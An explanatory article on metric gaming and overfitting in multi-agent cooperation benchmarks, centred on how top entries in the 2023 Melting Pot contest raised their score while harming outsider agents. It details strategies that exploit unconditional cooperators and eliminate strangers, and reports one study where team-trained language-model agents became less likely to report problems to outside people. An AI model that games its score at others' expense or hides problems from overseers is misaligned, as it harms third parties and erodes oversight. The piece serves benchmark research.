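# Metric Gaming and Overfitting in Multi-Agent Cooperation Benchmarks

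## How cooperation contests work

Multi-agent cooperation benchmarks are standard tests of how well artificial agents cooperate. Researchers have several agents play a game in which everyone can gain by cooperating but each agent can also gain at the others' expense, then give the result a numerical score. In a contest, that score decides who wins. The score can rise for reasons that have little to do with cooperation. An agent may have overfitted, meaning that it does well on the cases its developers used while building it and worse on new cases of the same kind. Or someone may have gamed the metric, raising the score in ways that do not serve its purpose.

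Much of the evidence comes from the 2023 Melting Pot contest. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, ran it with Google DeepMind and MIT as part of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. More than 600 people in over 100 teams took part. The organisers built the final test from situations that no entrant had seen. Even so, their report, *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), found that high-ranked entries often served their own group and failed to cooperate with the other players.

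### Mixed motives and social dilemmas

In some multi-agent games, all players share an objective, so nobody has a reason to hold back. Overcooked, a cooking game that researchers often use as a benchmark, is one example. In other games, such as chess, one player's win is the other's loss. Mixed-motive games lie between the two. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) describes them as settings where the players' objectives partly overlap and partly conflict, and lists supply chains and joint ventures among the real-world examples.

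A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which players who each look after themselves bring about a worse result for the group. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the usual illustration. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, set the payoffs as follows, with the row player's reward first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
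|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 (total 6) | 0, 5 (total 5) |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 (total 5) | 1, 1 (total 2) |

A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) calls the first incentive greed and the second fear, and requires at least one of them for a social dilemma. It also requires each player to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection (3 vs. 1) and to being the only cooperator (3 vs. 0), and mutual cooperation to give a larger total than one-sided exploitation (6 vs. 5). Without that last condition, two players could do just as well by taking turns exploiting each other.

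The contest measures social welfare by adding up all players' rewards. Trivedi and colleagues chose the sum for simplicity and acknowledge alternatives, such as the Rawlsian measure, which depends only on the worst-off player's reward.

Some mixed-motive games are hard for a different reason. In a bargaining problem the players would all gain from an agreement, but they want different agreements and may end up with none.

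### Substrate plus background population equals scenario

Melting Pot is a suite of small grid-world games for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards (reinforcement learning). *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) summarizes its method as an equation: substrate + background population = scenario.

The *substrate* is the game world without its players: the map, resources, rules and rewards. Entrants submit agents, called the *focal population*, and the organisers supply the other players, called the *background population*. Each test, or *scenario*, combines a substrate with a background population and fixes how many places each population gets. The focal agents can practise in the substrate for as long as their developers like, but they meet the background players only in the test and get no further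 training once it starts. Researchers call this a *zero-shot* test.

Leibo and colleagues point out that building a new test for a single agent takes about as much work as designing a new computer game. With several agents, changing the co-players changes the task, so the organisers can get many tests out of one game by training new co-players. They train these bots by rewarding particular habits, and combine the habits with short scripts. One Clean Up bot, for example, cleans only while other players are cleaning. For the 2023 contest, the organisers published 22 scenarios that entrants could study, and ranked the entries on 51 *held-out* scenarios that entrants could not inspect.

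Scenarios come in two modes. In *resident mode*, the focal players are the majority, and the scenario tests whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar players join them. In *visitor mode*, they are the minority and have to adapt to the background players' habits. Clean Up, for example, has seven players. In one of its visitor-mode scenarios, three focal players join four background players who clean regardless of what anyone else does. In one of its resident-mode scenarios, four focal players join three background players who never clean. A good entry has to do well in both modes, because its designer does not know how many of its agents will play at once. That number matters because a group of agents that each take too much can ruin a shared resource, even if one such agent might do no harm.

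The organisers ranked entries by *focal score*, the average reward per focal player. The *background return*, the average reward per background player in the same test, did not count towards the ranking. Agents could not send one another messages, but they could convey information through visible actions. A *recognition signal* is a pattern of actions by which agents from the same submission identify one another.

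### The four games

**Clean Up** has seven players, who earn 1 point for each apple they collect in an orchard. Pollution builds up in a nearby river and slows apple growth, then stops it past a certain level. Cooperating means leaving the orchard for a while to clean the river, which benefits everybody but earns the cleaner nothing directly.

In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms and earn rewards over time from walls they have painted in their own colour. They can also fire a beam that, after two hits, destroys a wall or permanently removes a player, whose walls others can then claim. Players cooperate by staying in their own rooms and leaving their neighbours alone.

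**Allelopathic Harvest** has sixteen players and 348 berry plants in three colours. Berries of each colour ripen faster when more plants have that colour. Half the players prefer red berries and half prefer green, and a player gets 2 points for a berry of its preferred colour and 1 for any other. Players cooperate by spending time replanting towards one common colour, even if it is the other group's favourite, instead of only eating ripe berries.

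**Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena** lets eight players walk around gathering green tokens, which stand for cooperation, and red tokens, which stand for defection. When one player fires an interaction beam at another, both receive rewards from the payoff table above, weighted by the tokens each carries. For example, a player with three green tokens and one red counts as three-quarters cooperative.

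Clean Up is a dilemma about providing a public good. Allelopathic Harvest poses a similar dilemma and adds a bargaining problem. In Territory: Rooms, players can easily find a peaceful way to divide the territory, but one greedy player can set off a wider fight. Learning to cooperate in one of these games therefore doesn't teach an agent to cooperate in the others.

### What the organisers wanted to measure

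Trivedi and colleagues loosely define *cooperative intelligence* as how well an agent can reach its own goals by means that also raise social welfare, across many environments and alongside many kinds of other agents. They adapted this from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. The organisers added social welfare because they wanted to encourage skills that favour cooperation in particular, and some skills that help agents cooperate are just as useful for other ends. For example, an agent that can credibly commit to a peaceful agreement can also credibly commit to a threat.

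Cooperation contests pair agents with strangers because agents need to work with many kinds of others. Agents that train together adapt to one another, and Agapiou and colleagues warn that researchers who never test outside the group may mistake this for progress. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a fleet of self-driving cars. The manufacturer cannot know whether its cars will be rare and mostly meet human drivers and competitors' vehicles, or sell so well that they mostly meet each other. The mix might also change from one day to the next, for instance if a competitor recalls its cars. So the fleet has to perform well across a range of social situations and with drivers it never met in training, including human ones. It also has to pass what Leibo and colleagues call a universalization test, meaning that its behavior must still work if everyone adopts it. A car that always pushes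 in at junctions may get through traffic quickly, but only as long as other cars don't do the same.

The contest then had to connect the definition to a score. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, the page that announced the event, did this by describing settings in which agents *must* cooperate to attain a high average reward. If this is true, a high focal score is good evidence of cooperation, and leaving the background players' rewards out of the ranking does little harm.

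The organisers' selection rule was weaker than this. Trivedi and colleagues write that they kept to scenarios where an agent *can* achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. This allows scenarios where the agent can achieve them equally well, or better, by other means. The successor contest, which used language-model agents in a text-based environment called Concordia, closed this gap in its definitions. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) considers only *cooperation-eliciting* settings, where an agent performs well if and only if it takes up opportunities for mutual gain. The definition doesn't guarantee that a given scenario has this property, so each scenario still has to be checked.

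### Three different faults

A high score can mislead in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

Overfitting is the most familiar problem. Cooperating agents often overfit by depending on partners they know. In another Melting Pot game, eight players earn rewards only when they all gather tokens of the same colour, which can be any of three. A group that trains together may settle on red and score well, but a member placed among players who settled on blue earns little until it adapts. To detect this, researchers compare *self-play*, where agents play with copies of themselves or their training partners, with *cross-play*, where they play with independently trained agents. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) interprets a large gap between the two average scores as a sign that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions from their training.

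A score can also measure the wrong thing, and then even an agent that handles new cases perfectly may be doing something its designers did not want. One of the 22 public scenarios of the 2023 contest places one focal player among seven background players who cooperate unconditionally in the Prisoner's Dilemma game. Agapiou and colleagues state that the focal player earns the most by always defecting. It collects 5 instead of 3 from each encounter, while the pair's total drops from 6 to 5. They add that the focal player would not know beforehand what sort of players it faces, though the green tokens run short when everybody else is gathering them, and an attentive agent could infer from this that the others are cooperating. An agent that is better at reading its partners therefore gains more in this scenario by exploiting them.

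The third fault is that people deliberately game the score. One example from outside cooperation research is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a few preferred companies privately test several versions of a model and publish only the result they chose. Votes are noisy, so the best of several results tends to be a lucky one. In the paper's simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. In its experiments on the live site, a company could gain an advantage this way even with identical models.

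The pattern in these cases is usually called Goodhart's law. In a paper for a 1975 conference, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government relies on it for control. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, called the remark a "jocular footnote". His own estimate of the demand for money in Britain had broken down within a couple of years, and he had noticed that in most developed countries the worst breakdown nearly always affected the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) credits Marilyn Strathern with the broader version, which covers any measure that people turn into a target. It adds that machine learning is especially exposed because training a model already means optimising a measure.

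The law covers all three faults, so it is little help in telling them apart. The word "overfitting" causes a similar difficulty in the contest report. Trivedi and colleagues use it both for agents that maximised the focal score but failed to cooperate with the background players and for teams that excelled in a few of the four games but did badly in the rest. Neither use quite matches the ordinary meaning, which is doing well on familiar cases and badly on unfamiliar ones. Every entrant knew all four games in advance, so a weak result in one of them points instead to an average that let strong games make up for weak ones. An agent that profits at the background players' expense may do so just as reliably in new scenarios as in old ones. More held-out tests would expose an agent that had memorised its partners, but an agent that exploits them could keep scoring well.

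## How a group's score can rise while total welfare falls

The formula that ranked the contest entries leaves out the background players' rewards. An entry can therefore take from them without lowering its score, unless they retaliate or the damage reduces the focal players' own rewards in some other way. Its score can rise while total welfare falls if the background players together lose more than the focal players together gain.

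### The focal score and the welfare sum

For one scenario with N players, the focal score is

F = (1/m) × Σ cᵢ E[Rᵢ], summed over all players i = 1, …, N.

Rᵢ is the return of player i, the total reward it collects in one episode (a complete play of the game). E is the expected value, which the organisers estimate by averaging over many episodes because chance affects both the games and the agents. cᵢ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a background player, so the sum includes only focal players. Dividing by m, the number of focal players, gives the average return per focal player.

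Background players still influence F, since their actions affect how much the focal players can earn. Only their own earnings drop out. If there are n of them and their average return is B, total welfare is

W = mF + nB.

Suppose a team changes its agents, so that F changes by ΔF and B by ΔB. Welfare then changes by mΔF + nΔB, which is negative whenever the focal group's total gain is smaller than the background players' total loss.

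An invented example has two focal players and one background player:

| | Each focal player | Background player | F | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three leave each other alone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| The pair removes the third player | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

The pair gains 2 in total and the third player loses 3. A ranking by F puts the second policy first.

In visitor mode, the harm can be harder to notice because it is spread over many players. Suppose one focal player gains 1 while seven background players lose 0.2 each. F rises by 1 and B falls by only 0.2, but the seven losses total 1.4, so W falls by 0.4. Comparing F with B therefore requires multiplying each by its number of players and using raw rewards, since separately rescaled scores can't be meaningfully added.

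The welfare sum can also hide large losses to individual players, as Territory: Rooms illustrates. Agapiou and colleagues set the average income from a painted wall at 0.01 points per time step. When somebody repaints a removed player's wall, it yields nothing for 25 steps while the paint dries. If the attackers repaint immediately, the group loses only 0.25 points per wall. The attackers collect the rest of the income, so the victim's loss in B and their gain in F nearly cancel in W. If they instead destroy a wall with 900 steps left to play, the group loses 9 points. A player can thus lose almost everything while W barely changes, as long as the attackers repaint the walls quickly rather than destroy them, though the Rawlsian measure would reflect the loss.

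### When the score and welfare agree

Ordinary self-play training has no background players, so n is 0 and W is N times F. Whenever the average score rises there, welfare rises too. The score can rise while welfare falls only when background players are present. Leibo and colleagues also propose a universalization mode, which fills every place with copies of a single agent. It exposes free riders and overly specialised agents, but a policy that harms only outsiders can pass it because no outsiders are present.

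Score and welfare also agree if all players receive the same reward, or if whatever raises the focal players' rewards leaves the others no worse off. One example is the Clean Up scenario whose four background players always clean. The cleaners rarely eat, so, as Agapiou and colleagues point out, the focal players maximise social welfare by eating, even though this winning behavior looks selfish. If they helped clean instead, ripe apples would go to waste and both F and W would fall.

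Background players can also align the focal group's score with total welfare by retaliating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma game, some of these bots cooperate until another player has defected on them a set number of times, then defect against everyone for the rest of the episode. A focal player that exploits them early loses its later gains from cooperation. In the 2021 version of Melting Pot, episodes always lasted 1,000 steps, and Leibo and colleagues noted that the best strategy was probably to cooperate until near the end, then defect when the bots had no time left to respond. In Melting Pot 2.0, the game runs for at least 1,000 steps and then has a 10% chance of ending after every further 100. A player can no longer predict which encounter will be the last, so defecting always puts future gains from cooperation at risk.

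### A cooperative route and a better harmful one

Trivedi and colleagues define an entry's cooperative intelligence as its average focal score over the selected scenarios. Their account of what counts as cooperative includes welfare (W), but this formula does not, so only the organisers' rule for selecting scenarios connects the score to welfare.

The rule is too weak to make F a safe guide. It requires only that some policy serves both the agent's goals and social welfare, which does not imply that the policies with the *highest* F are good for welfare. The invented three-player game satisfies the rule, since everyone can earn 3 in peace, yet the pair still scores higher by removing the third player. The contest's public scenario with seven unconditional cooperators has the same structure, because a visitor can do well by cooperating but does best by defecting.

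The designers' notes describe several scenarios in which a focal group can raise its score while lowering total welfare. In a 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma test, two unconditional cooperators join six focal players. Leibo and colleagues write that the focal group will do well by defecting against the newcomers, as long as it identifies them and does not defect against its own members. In Territory: Open, a related game without separate rooms, eight focal players meet a bot that claims a lot of territory but seldom fires its beam. According to the notes, the right response is often to shoot it early so that the others can divide the map among themselves. The designers were explaining how to score well and were not recommending this behavior for the real world, but their notes show that the difference between F and W was visible in the test suite two years before the contest.

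In one of the contest's public scenarios, an agent could learn a habit that is harmless there but harmful in other games. Eight focal players in Territory: Rooms share the map with a bot that does nothing. Agapiou and colleagues note that any player can easily remove the bot, which leaves eight players to share territory meant for nine. The bot earns nothing because it claims no walls, so removing it doesn't reduce B, and W can even rise if another player uses the walls it left unclaimed. If the agent does the same to a stranger who does earn rewards, the stranger will lose them.

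The way the organisers scaled the scores creates another problem. AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest, told entrants that it would normalise each scenario's focal score to make the games comparable. *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains that a normalised score above 1 means an entry beat the best baseline, and a score below 0 means it did worse than the worst baseline. The baselines included *exploiters*, agents that train directly on a test scenario to maximise their own reward. In scenarios where exploiting others increases that reward, an exploiter can set the top of the scale.

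The effect can be large. When the 2021 agents visited unconditional cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma game, the exploiter averaged 55.7 points and a random agent averaged 1.9. An agent trained on its own reward earned 30.9, or 0.54 on the normalised scale, while a version of the same agent trained on the group's reward earned 5.7, or 0.07. Someone who saw only the normalised scores would conclude that the second agent had learned almost nothing, but in games among its own kind it earned nearly three times as much as the first agent did among its own.

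### Why the designers chose the focal score

Leibo and colleagues wanted a primary metric that was rigorous and easy to interpret, and that would let researchers compare algorithms and see which problems remained unsolved. F suits this purpose because it gives one number per scenario, means the same thing in every game, and counts only the rewards of the agents under test, not those of the bots around them. Agapiou and colleagues add that total reward would not work across the whole suite, because in a zero-sum game it is zero however well anyone plays.

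That is a good reason for a suite that includes purely competitive games, but a weaker one for the contest, because none of its four games is zero-sum.

The designers did not think F was sufficient for every purpose. For judging whether agents are suitable for practical use, Leibo and colleagues proposed two secondary metrics. One was the background return B, as a possible indicator of how the agents would affect people. If B falls when the focal agents arrive, they may be causing side effects that F leaves out. The other was inequality among the background players, which shows whether a few of them get all the benefit or bear all the harm. They measured it as

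Q = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the return of background player i, with negative returns counted as zero. The fraction is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. Q is 1 when all n players earn the same, and falls to 1/n when one player earns everything.

Leibo and colleagues' trial of these metrics showed why it helps to have both. In Chicken, a game where two aggressive players do each other the most damage, agents trained on the group's reward greatly increased the background return but made it slightly less equal. The researchers suggest this happened because not every bot could find one of these generous partners to exploit.

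The trial excluded resident-mode scenarios because they contain too few background players for a good sample. Its results therefore don't cover the situation in the first invented example, where a focal majority acts against a stranger.

Ranking by F alone matters more in a contest than in a research paper. A researcher reading a results table can also look at the background return, but an entrant who wants to win has a reason to improve only F. Several leading entries improved only F, and the organisers later recommended additional welfare measures.

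### Training agents on the group's reward

Training agents on the whole group's reward, instead of their own, might stop them from exploiting strangers. Leibo and colleagues tried this with three learning algorithms, A3C, V-MPO and OPRE. They trained a selfish version of each, which learned from its own reward, and a prosocial version, whose members shared their rewards during training. Each agent trained for a billion steps per game and then played with strangers without learning further.

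Overall, the prosocial agents got lower focal scores than the selfish ones. The results for A3C show how much this depended on the game (average points per focal player):

| Game | Test | Selfish | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Self-play | 7.1 | 20.0 |
| | Visiting unconditional cooperators | 30.9 | 5.7 |
| Stag Hunt | Self-play | 29.8 | 26.0 |
| | Visiting hare hunters | 28.6 | 6.6 |
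| Clean Up | Self-play | 0.0 | 36.9 |
| | Joined by free riders | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| | Visiting altruists | 91.5 | 380.3 |

The low prosocial score among cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma is weak evidence that the agents are flawed. Exploiting these partners raises F, and the selfish agents did so. The rules of the 2021 version also helped them. After each encounter, the player with the smaller reward left the game for 200 steps and the winner kept its tokens, so a defector could go straight on to the next cooperator.

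In Stag Hunt, two players who hunt a stag together get 4 points each, a player who tries it alone gets nothing, and a player who hunts hare gets 2 whatever the other does. Among hare hunters, an agent that insists on the stag gives up the 2 points it would get from hare in each encounter, and its partner gains nothing in return, so here a low F does reflect a loss of welfare. Leibo and colleagues attribute such results to overfitting, because the prosocial agents had met only cooperative partners in training and defectors could exploit them.

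Shared rewards can also make learning harder. When every agent receives the same reward, each has difficulty working out which of its own actions helped, which is known as the credit assignment problem. An agent may also do nothing and still collect reward for its teammates' work, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. In a game where players keep chemical reactions going to produce food, OPRE's self-play score fell from 237.9 with individual rewards to 5.1 with shared ones. Exploitation cannot explain this drop, because agents in self-play do not meet strangers.

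Clean Up was the exception, since only the prosocial versions learned to play it significantly better than random agents. The selfish agents scored zero even when they played only with each other. With three free riders present, the exploiter, which learned only from its own reward, also scored zero, although it had trained on that scenario. Changing the reward did help, and the prosocial V-MPO agents scored 28.4 in the same scenario.

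When Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022, prosocial agents again did worse overall. They still did best in Clean Up, and now also in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and two games about sharing apple trees. The designers had changed the learning set-up, the scenarios and some of the rules, so the shift has several possible causes. The overall disadvantage is better established than the result for any single game. Sharing rewards may not help even where selfishness seems to be the problem. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) reports that reward sharing slightly reduced total welfare in Externality Mushrooms, another Melting Pot game, and concludes that the game may not be a social dilemma by the paper's definition.

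Focal scores also leave out how the prosocial agents affected background players. On average, background players earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones, except in the chemistry and cooking games, which the prosocial agents had not learned to play properly. Leibo and colleagues reported background returns only on a normalised scale, so readers cannot add them to the focal returns to determine which agents produced more total welfare.

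Another problem is defining the group. In self-play, the group is everyone in the game. In a test with strangers, a team that cares only about its own members' combined reward maximises mF, which is the same as maximising F when the number of focal players is fixed. In the invented example, the pair earns 6 in peace and 8 after removing the third player, so sharing all their rewards with each other would not protect that player.

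Recent work with language models also suggests that training agents on a shared reward may not make them cooperate outside the trained tasks. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine agents on a single collective reward. The teams got better at their tasks, but cooperation in separate collective-action experiments did not improve uniformly and varied with incentives and enforcement. The agents almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves, yet in two of three safety tests they became less likely to report problems to people outside the team. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded such reports, though their experiments do not isolate the cause.

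*Worse Together* (Paliskara and Namchittai, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each agent served one user. The teams produced worse group outcomes in all four environments, one of which was a clinic with a shared calendar. A single agent avoids both conflicts of interest and the need to coordinate with other agents, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from conflicts of interest.

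Leibo and colleagues concluded that agents will need to balance selfishness and prosociality according to the situation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly aims for an agent that achieves high collective welfare but stops cooperating when it has evidence that its partner is uncooperative. Such an agent would avoid the losses that prosocial agents suffered among defectors. Among unconditional cooperators, it would keep cooperating and so still rank below an agent that exploits them.

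## What the leading Melting Pot entries did

The 2023 Melting Pot contest offered $10,000 in prizes to the teams with the highest focal scores, with half going to first place. Seventy-three teams submitted agents during development, and 23 went on to the final. Each finalist could nominate up to three entries, and its best one counted. Trivedi and colleagues ran entries 80 times in each of the 51 held-out scenarios, for a total of 4,080 episodes per entry, though *Beyond the high score* notes that eight weaker entries got only 20 episodes per scenario.

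Eight of the 23 teams scored above 1.0, the level of the best earlier baselines. AIcrowd scaled the scores in each scenario to the best baseline for that scenario, averaged them within each game, then averaged the four games. A team that averaged 1.0 therefore met a standard that perhaps no single earlier agent had met. But the scale had no upper limit, so a very high score in one game could offset low scores in the others. A team with 2.2 in one game and 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 in the others would average 1.025.

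The eight teams' methods included hand-written rules, reinforcement learning with custom rewards, and a mix of imitation and reinforcement learning. The 95% confidence intervals around the leading teams' scores barely overlapped, so luck in individual episodes probably doesn't explain their ranking. Understanding how the agents earned their points requires looking at the rules and rewards that the teams wrote, which the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes for five of the leading teams.

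### The winning entry

A team called Marlshmallows won with four hand-written programs, one for each game.

In Territory: Rooms, its agents start with a fixed routine of turning and firing the beam that claims walls, so they can tell one another from outsiders. Each agent then heads for the nearest wall that is unclaimed or belongs to an outsider. From step 70, the agents break through walls to take walls like these in other rooms. If an agent can reach an outsider, it tries to get that player within range of its weapon while staying out of the outsider's range. It notices when the outsider has just fired and must wait for the weapon to recharge, and it retreats when it is injured or its own weapon is recharging.

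The program attacks players because they are outsiders, without checking whether they have attacked anyone or stayed peacefully in their rooms. The public scenarios gave the team little reason to be more selective. Two of the four Territory scenarios contained aggressors, and the other two contained bots that did nothing. No background player claimed its own walls and otherwise left its neighbours alone, so a team could practise attacking every outsider without ever harming a peaceful player who was earning something.

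The Prisoner's Dilemma program treats teammates like any other player. Its agents collect red tokens, which stand for defection, and take green ones only when they see no red. Once an agent has two tokens of either colour, it interacts with the nearest available player. Two Marlshmallows agents who meet will therefore often defect against each other and earn 1 point each instead of 3. Defecting also lowers their scores among bots that retaliate, which made up the background population in three of the six public scenarios for this game. When Trivedi and colleagues modelled the strengths of eight entries, the winner came out worst in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

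In Clean Up, the agents line up along the west wall. At step 35, the two closest to the water become cleaners, and the others only pick apples. A cleaner leaves for the orchard if it has seen no pollution for 20 steps or has seen enough other players in the water (two for one cleaner, three for the other). It returns to the river when it has seen no apples for three steps. Under these rules, the group leaves the cleaning to background players willing to do it, but cleans when nobody else will, which also benefits players outside the group.

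In Allelopathic Harvest, the agents go to the nearest ripe berry. If there are none, they replant other berries red. They also fire at green players within range, which punishes planting green because players take on the colour of the berries they plant. The team also submitted a version that prefers green berries. Pushing for a common colour is cooperative in this game, but two of the three public scenarios place the focal players in a population that has already settled on a colour, red in one and green in the other. An agent that always plants the same colour will work against the convention in one of these scenarios and slow ripening for everyone, at least until its own colour takes over.

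The winning entry was therefore less uniformly hostile than its reputation suggests. Only the Territory program singles out outsiders for attack.

Trivedi and colleagues attribute the team's success largely to repeated refinement. Its developers could watch a program play, find a weakness and change the rule in the program that caused it, because people can easily understand the rules of these four games. The organisers suggest that trained agents might have had the advantage in more intricate games.

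### A hand-coded entry that reacted to behavior

Another leading team, monkey_king, also wrote its rules by hand, but its agents paid more attention to what other players did.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a monkey_king agent gathers five tokens and tries to cooperate. If other players repeatedly defect against it, it starts collecting red tokens and defects from then on. The team set the threshold for this switch at five defections.

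In Territory: Rooms, each agent spends the first 35 steps painting the walls of its own room. It then stands in the middle and keeps watch. If a neighbour paints over the agent's walls, the agent repaints them and paints the neighbour's walls too. If someone starts breaking through a wall, the agent waits at the damaged spot and shoots the intruder after it enters. From step 100, the agent also claims neighbouring walls that nobody has taken. From step 200, if it sees that most walls in the room above are unclaimed, it breaks in, attacks anyone inside and paints the room.

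These rules would mostly leave a peaceful neighbour alone if it had claimed its own walls. An idle neighbour could become a target late in the game, but it would have no income to lose. The Marlshmallows program would attack either neighbour.

In the remaining two games, the teams' rules were similar. The monkey_king agents also form a line in Clean Up, then divide the work according to how many of them there are:

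| Focal agents | Always clean | Clean when needed | Eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 1 | The rest |

In Allelopathic Harvest, the agents plant red berries and fire at green or blue players when no red or grey player is in range. Even agents that prefer green berries plant red ones, giving up some of their own reward for a common colour. The game was meant to elicit this kind of compromise.

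### Learned agents with hand-written aims

Other leading teams trained their agents by reinforcement learning, but wrote rewards or rules in addition to the game's points. These additions show what the teams wanted the agents to do.

**rookie**, a team of three students at Xiamen University, came second. They trained their agents on the sum of the group's rewards, using a method that estimates how much each agent contributes to the total. They then constrained the agents' choices with hand-written "prior strategies" (Qin, Deng and Deng, 2024, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration*).

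The team writes in its abstract that the framework achieved "nuanced cooperation", but for Territory: Rooms it writes that players "should be extremely aggressive". Its agents first paint only the middle of each of the four surrounding walls to identify one another, then encroach on other players' territory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the team wanted agents that would cooperate with their own group and "weakly cooperate or even strongly defect" against everyone else. It built a cruder version, in which each agent receives a fixed strategy, cooperation or defection, when it enters the game and collects only the matching tokens. To protect teammates, defectors cannot start an interaction.

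The same team used almost no prior strategies in Clean Up, and its entry ranked first in that game at one point in the contest. The team penalised agents for lingering in open space, an empty orchard or a clean river, and added a selfish outsider to the training games.

**Tess-v1** replaced the points in each game with its own reward list:

| Game | Rewards | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Allelopathic Harvest, first version | Eating a berry: +1; replanting a berry red: +1; eliminating a player who plants another colour: +1 | Replanting a berry another colour: −1; eliminating a player who plants red: −0.1 |
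| Clean Up | Eating an apple: +0.1; cleaning the water: +0.1 | None |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Taking a green token: +1; interacting cooperatively: +30 | Taking a red token: −1; destroying a green token: −10 |
| Territory: Rooms | Capturing a wall: +0.75; eliminating a player: +1 | Destroying a wall: −0.05 |

Territory: Rooms gives no points for eliminating a player, but the team added a bonus for it. The bonus equals the average income from one painted wall over 100 steps and is larger than the reward for capturing a wall. An agent gets it whether the victim is an aggressor or a peaceful neighbour. In three of the four parallel training games, one active agent played among players who did nothing. In the fourth, nine copies of the agent played together, which the team hoped would make it more cooperative.

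In Harvest, the agents came to value shooting too highly, so the team cut the bonus for eliminating a player to 0.5 and raised the reward for eating to 1.25. The team also found that agents that trained only with each other forgot how to use the weapon, because after a while they all planted the same colour. To prevent this, it trained 4 learning agents alongside 12 that acted at random.

Elsewhere, Tess-v1 rewarded cooperation quite generously. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its rewards pushed agents towards cooperating with everybody. In Clean Up, an agent that had cleaned within the last ten steps received credit whenever any player ate an apple, so it learned to clean where cleaning helped apples grow.

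**MeltingTeam** wrote that the ideal strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with its own group and defect against the background players. It could not build such an agent in the time available because telling the two groups apart using images was too difficult. Instead, it gave agents 3 points for mutual cooperation and nothing for any other outcome, which trained them to cooperate with everyone, including background players. The team chose this because pure cooperation generally earned a higher focal score than pure defection.

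For Territory: Rooms, MeltingTeam trained one agent among idle players, then two, then three or four. From the second stage on, it rewarded agents for hitting others with the weapon but penalized them for firing it, so that they would destroy fewer walls. In Allelopathic Harvest, it got its best results without any reward for shooting. In Clean Up, each agent learned from the average reward of all agents, plus a small bonus for cleaning.

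### Evidence that background players lost out

Trivedi and colleagues examined the 12 highest-ranked entries to find out how these designs affected other players. They compared focal scores with background returns, looked at each game separately and watched videos.

Entries with high focal scores often left the background players with low returns, so the organisers concluded that these entries served their own group. They published the returns only as plots, for the whole contest and for each game. Readers can compare the teams visually but cannot calculate how many points the background players lost, or whether the focal players gained more than that.

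The clearest example is a video of Territory: Rooms in which two focal agents work together to eliminate the only background player, then share the territory. The Marlshmallows and rookie strategies aim for this behavior. The organisers call it anti-social but do not say what kind of bot the agents killed. If the bot was peaceful and earning rewards, the focal agents took those rewards away. If it was one of the idle bots, it lost nothing, and if it was an aggressor, eliminating it may have protected other players.

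Coordination within a group did not always hurt outsiders. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* shows a Clean Up scenario in which background players start cleaning once a focal agent does. The focal agents form a line, recognise one another, get the background players to start cleaning and then switch to eating apples. The organisers say this is not necessarily anti-social. The background players do more than their share of the work, but the river gets cleaned and more apples grow.

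The top two teams also did very badly in some games, but the scoring rule let them make up for it in a few where they excelled. Trivedi and colleagues think the teams had probably overfitted their agents to certain games. But Qin and colleagues blame a bug for rookie's poor result in Allelopathic Harvest. Rookie's agents were supposed to identify themselves by turning blue, a colour that few players plant, but the team had swapped the codes for red and blue and discovered the mistake only on the last day. The winner's weakness in the Prisoner's Dilemma fits its agents' rules, which make them defect against teammates and provoke bots that retaliate.

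### The missing comparison

The low background returns would be easier to interpret if the organisers had also run the same bots with a neutral group, such as agents that defend their own rooms but never invade others. All teams faced the same scenarios, so if the bots earned less with one entry than with another, the entries probably caused the difference. But this does not show that either entry made the bots worse off than ordinary agents would have, because some bots may earn little with almost any group.

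A low background return can result from behavior the organisers wanted. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page gave "sanctioning defectors" as an example of cooperative behavior. When focal agents punish a free rider or fight off an aggressor, that player's return falls, while total welfare may rise. Focal agents that let free riders exploit them can produce a high background return. An average over all scenarios mixes these cases, so separate figures for bots that cooperate, bots that retaliate and bots that attack would help.

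Researchers could still compare total welfare by running the winning agents and a neutral group in the same scenarios and recording each player's raw points. Marlshmallows has published its code, and the organisers said they would release the held-out scenarios.

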